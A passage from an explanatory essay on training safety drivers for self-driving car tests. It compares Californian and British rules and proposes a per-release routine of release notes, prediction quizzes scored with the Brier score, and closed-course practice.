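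A lawyer could argue that California requires retraining anyway, because a driver who hasn't been told about a new version's new limitations no longer "knows the limitations" and shouldn't be testing the car. This reading is sensible, but without a test of drivers' knowledge, the department would find it hard to show before an accident that a driver didn't know the limitations.

California requires such an assessment for remote drivers and remote assistants, but not for safety drivers. A remote driver steers and brakes the car from somewhere else, and a remote assistant advises the car when it meets a situation it can't handle. Both must have "training and assessment of knowledge about the automated driving system", and the company must certify them for each type of task and keep records.

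A safety driver has to judge whether the car will cope, which years of ordinary driving didn't teach him. That is a reason to extend the wording for remote staff to test drivers, although there is a case for treating the two jobs differently, since a safety driver can see the road and uses familiar controls, while a remote assistant knows only what the screen shows. The change would be small, and it would give the department something to inspect.

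British guidance sets a higher standard for what safety drivers should know, but is less binding. The UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023) says they should understand the technology's capabilities and potential limitations "as completely as possible". They should be able to anticipate when they will need to step in and know exactly how control passes between them and the car. Preferably, they should also have extensive experience with the vehicle on closed roads or test tracks. The code also expects companies to keep training their drivers and recommends that companies consider how to measure drivers' performance.

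The code's separate passage on software calls for companies to record which version each vehicle is running and to test every revision, usually on the bench and in simulation, then on a track, and only then on public roads. The passage doesn't mention drivers, so a company could follow it fully and keep a complete record of how each version differs from the last without ever showing that record to its safety drivers.

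The phrase "as completely as possible" is also hard to apply. A company that believes its drivers are poor at learning technology, as P15 thought his employer did, could say that a two-hour talk was as complete as possible. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the code is non-statutory and still covers trials with a safety driver now that Britain has a separate pilot scheme for vehicles without one. Failing to follow the code can still count against a company in court. The passages described here date from November 2023. The current wording may differ because the government revised the code on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to the update history of the UK government's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

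The British Standards Institution (BSI) gives more detailed guidance in PAS 1884, *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling. Guide*, which is free to download. Its summary lists training topics including the vehicle's expected and unexpected behaviour, the conditions it is designed for, the test route, hazards, handover points, and the criteria for abandoning a test. The guide also covers skills testing, refresher training, and records of training and performance.

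| | California's rules (2026) | UK code (2023 wording) | PAS 1884 (BSI's summary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of the system | Required | Expected, "as completely as possible" | Expected and unexpected behaviour; design conditions |
| How the system works | Instruction on the technology, with no detail | Drivers should understand the systems, with no detail | Not among the listed topics |
| Retraining after a software change | Not explicit | Continuous training, with no link to versions | Refresher training, with no trigger given |
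| Test of understanding | None for test drivers; an assessment for remote staff | Companies should consider measuring performance | Skills testing |

A skills test may show that a driver can take over quickly but not whether he knows when he will need to. The Chinese companies' exams had this weakness.

BSI explains that PAS 1884 also leaves out the role of the test engineer. This may be reasonable in a guide to safety operators, but the Chinese drivers said they learned most from engineers. A company could follow the guide and still let each engineer decide whether to explain anything.

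### What Chu and colleagues propose

Chu and colleagues want companies to value drivers' technical knowledge and give them learning material they can follow. They recommend long-term mentoring, so that drivers can keep judging the system's performance and weaknesses as it changes. Drivers told the researchers that companies assessed and trained them too little after the first months, so the researchers want companies to correct drivers' mental models promptly, through regular feedback and short, clear explanations of how the system works. They also recommend a better channel for drivers' reports and a role for drivers in development, data collection and analysis.

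They suggest that lessons should let people do something, see the result and get quick feedback, since drivers preferred this to theory. They cite, among other work, a virtual-reality game for training people in highly automated driving. But they point out that most research on such training was done in laboratories and simulators, and that little is known about how well the experience transfers to the road.

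Their most ambitious idea is for the car to track how the driver's mental model is changing, with communication in both directions. If the driver expected the car to brake for a box, the car could then warn him that it wouldn't. But it could only warn him about boxes it had detected, so he would still have to notice the others himself.

Chu and colleagues did not test these proposals. They based them on what drivers said was missing, which is a good way to identify problems but a less reliable way to predict what will work. P14 and P16, for example, wanted more training on hardware, which drivers found easier to understand than algorithms and more useful in their daily work. If a company taught drivers only about hardware, they would learn more about the part of the car they already suspect first when something goes wrong.

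Hardware could still be a good place to start. A teacher could show drivers the lidar's measurements of a cardboard box, which look like a box, and then show them that the software labelled it a plastic bag. The drivers would begin with something they can see and touch, and would learn that a car with good sensors may still drive into the box.

The researchers also don't say who the mentors should be. A senior safety driver would probably be better at teaching what the car does, and an engineer at teaching why it does it. But at companies like P21's, where the senior driver is held responsible for a trainee's accident, he has little reason to let the trainee find out what the car would have done if nobody had taken over.

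### A routine for one release

The routine below is a hypothetical example of how a company could put these proposals into practice each time it releases software. Some of its steps have much better evidence behind them than others.

Suppose that version 12 arrives on a Monday. As in the earlier example, engineers have raised the confidence that the software needs before it brakes for an object, because version 11 kept stopping for plastic bags. The engineer responsible for the release writes a one-page note, and an experienced safety driver edits it:

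> Version 12 brakes less often for rubbish because it needs stronger evidence that something is there before it brakes. This affects solid objects too. When we ran it on last month's recordings, it did not brake for 40 bags and three cardboard boxes that version 11 had braked for. It does not slow down for the new crossing outside the school, because the crossing is not on the map yet, and drivers should expect the same at any newly painted crossing. We have not tested this version at night or in heavy rain. Drivers should take over for any box in their lane without waiting to see whether the car brakes.

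The engineer would probably have stopped after the first paragraph, since the release was about rubbish, so the company has to require that the note also cover side effects and untested conditions. The driver who edits the note can ask which objects and which streets the engineer means. Having both of them work on the note combines the strengths that Hinds and colleagues found in teaching by beginners and by experts.

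In Beggiato's simulator study, drivers who received a correct description of their cruise control prepared for difficult situations before one had surprised them, so a note like this can help. Drivers also forgot limitations they didn't encounter, so the company should list each old fault in every note until engineers have fixed it.

A driver may sign the note without having understood it. So before taking version 12 out, he watches 20 short recordings that stop just before the car has to act, and gives the probability that the car will slow down. Then he sees what it did. The company can grade his answers with the Brier score, which forecasters use to judge probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability he gave and the outcome (1 if the car slowed down, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

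Suppose one recording shows a box that version 12 doesn't slow down for. A driver who was 90% sure the car would slow down scores 0.81. One who said 50% scores 0.25, and one who had understood the note and said 10% scores 0.01. Someone who didn't know and answered 50% every time would average exactly 0.25, so a driver with a higher average would have done better by answering that way.

A driver's average score can hide a wrong theory that usually gives the right answer. If he thinks the car recognises crossings by their stripes, when it relies on the map, he will still predict correctly at most crossings. The company can catch this with two recordings, one of an old crossing that is on the map but has lost its stripes, and one of the new crossing outside the school, which has stripes but isn't on the map yet. He will expect the car to slow down only at the new crossing, but it will slow down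 only at the old one, so the engineer will know what to explain to him.

Twenty recordings are too few to rank drivers. A driver who would judge 80% of all such scenes correctly will typically get between 14 and 18 out of 20, depending on which scenes come up. If the company used the scores to decide whom to dismiss, drivers would also have a strong reason to share the answers. It is better to use the scores to decide what to teach next.

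Most recordings show what an older version did, so engineers have to run version 12 on them in simulation before they can make the questions. Because simulation is less reliable in busy traffic, the company may have to leave out scenes such as crowded junctions until it has recordings of the new version.

A driver who answers correctly at a desk may still brake too late. Some of the Volvo employees hit the kind of object that trainers had told them the car wouldn't detect. So after the recordings, our driver goes to a closed course and makes 12 runs towards a soft dummy box. Engineers have set the car to ignore the box on four runs and to stop or steer round it on the other eight. He doesn't know which runs are which, and the company counts both late takeovers and needless ones.

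The Volvo experiment gives two reasons for drivers to practise the particular failure they are likely to meet. Telling people about it wasn't enough, and neither was showing them a different failure, the drift out of the lane. But the experiment didn't test whether repeated practice works. Drivers on a closed course expect something to go wrong, so they might do well there and still react slowly in their third uneventful week on the road. The company could skip this practice for a release that changes only, say, how the car parks.

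After the first shift with version 12, five drivers meet an engineer for 15 minutes. Before they talk, each driver writes down what surprised him and his best guess at the cause. Someone as cautious as P23 can take part because everyone has to guess. The engineer hears the wrong guesses, which Tullis and Feder's work suggests he needs. He then says what he thinks happened, how sure he is, and what he can't explain. He should have no say over the drivers' contracts. The company should count the meeting as part of his job, because otherwise he will cancel it whenever testing runs late.

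The last step is for the company to answer drivers' reports by telling them what it has found, even if it doesn't fix every fault quickly. If P15 had received a reply as brief as "We haven't looked at this yet", he or she would have known that somebody had read the reports about the intersection. The evidence for this step comes only from the interviews, which suggest that answers matter to drivers but don't show that answering them improves takeovers.

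### What the routine would cost

A driver might spend 20 minutes on the note and the recordings, 40 on the closed course and 15 in the meeting. If the company releases a version every ten eight-hour shifts, the total is 75 minutes out of 80 hours, or 1.6% of the driver's working time. For 50 drivers in groups of five, the meetings would take an engineer two and a half hours per release.

The closed course and the reports would take more time. Fifty drivers using the track one at a time would occupy it for 33 hours. If each driver filed two reports per shift, the company would receive 1,000 reports before the next version, and answering them at five minutes each would take 83 hours. But many reports would be about the same few places, so engineers could group them and send one answer to everyone who had reported the same intersection.

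These numbers are guesses, and a small company that updates its software every night couldn't follow the full routine. It could still write the note, and reserve the recordings and the track for versions that change how the car brakes or steers around people and obstacles. To do this, the company has to know which versions make such changes, and not knowing would be a more serious problem than a limited training budget.

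In California, a company that changes its training programme has to submit a revised application to the DMV and pay $70. The fee is trivial, but the forms could be a nuisance for a course that changes with every release. A company could probably avoid most of them by describing the routine once in its course outline and treating each note as part of the routine, although the DMV would have to agree that a new note isn't a material change. The DMV also requires companies to describe, as part of their argument that testing is safe, how their safety management uses feedback loops. A record of drivers' reports and the engineers' answers would be good evidence of such a loop.

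### Whether drivers need to know how the car works

Most of this routine teaches drivers what the car will do. Someone could argue that this is enough, and that the note on version 12 needn't mention the map or the software's confidence, because the driver brakes for a box in the same way whatever the reason the car ignored it. Beggiato's drivers didn't need to be taught how radar works to prepare for their cruise control's failures. British and Californian officials seem to lean towards this view, since they are more specific about limits than about mechanisms.

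A company can't list every scene in which the car will fail. It could tell drivers that the car doesn't slow down at the new crossing outside the school, and add to the list whenever the council paints another. Or it could tell them that the car finds crossings on its map. This explanation is shorter and also covers crossings that the council hasn't painted yet, which a driver who has only seen the list would have no reason to worry about.

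This suggests that the company should explain a mechanism if understanding it would change where drivers expect trouble. Drivers should know that the car gets the locations of crossings from a map, that detecting an object and braking for it are separate steps, and that a change meant for bags can also affect how the car handles boxes. They don't need to know the lidar's wavelength or how engineers adjust a neural network's weights, unless they are curious, as several of the Chinese drivers were.

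Choosing this way also partly answers the complaint that technical knowledge is expensive to teach and soon out of date. The separate steps from sensing to braking may stay much the same for years, so an engineer can explain them once, in a lesson with time for questions. The confidence threshold belongs in the release note because it may change next week.

Overconfidence is a more serious worry. A driver who has learned why the car brakes may think he understands it better than he does, as people do with zips and bicycles. Even accurate knowledge can be dangerous if it gives him a reason to wait. Suppose an engineer explains that the car often brakes late for boxes because it takes another half second to confirm what they are. The next time the car doesn't slow down, the driver may think it is still confirming what is ahead. In the earlier example, waiting one second turned a safe stop into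 a collision.

A company can reduce this risk by explaining failures more than successes, and by making it a rule that drivers never delay a takeover because of an explanation. The recordings should also help, because a driver who is confidently wrong about six of 20 scenes finds out without endangering anyone. Asking drivers to explain their predictions may also make them more modest about their understanding, as it did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. But that modesty may not last through a month of smooth driving, and training didn't stop the Volvo employees who crashed from trusting the car.

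If a car runs on a single learned network, the engineers may have no reliable explanation of its behavior to teach. They may know that version 12 ignored three boxes in last month's recordings, and perhaps that all three were on empty roads, but not whether the empty road was the reason. The note should describe the three scenes and say that the cause is unknown. A confident explanation about brake lights would be easier to remember, but if it were wrong, the driver would be most alert on the wrong roads.
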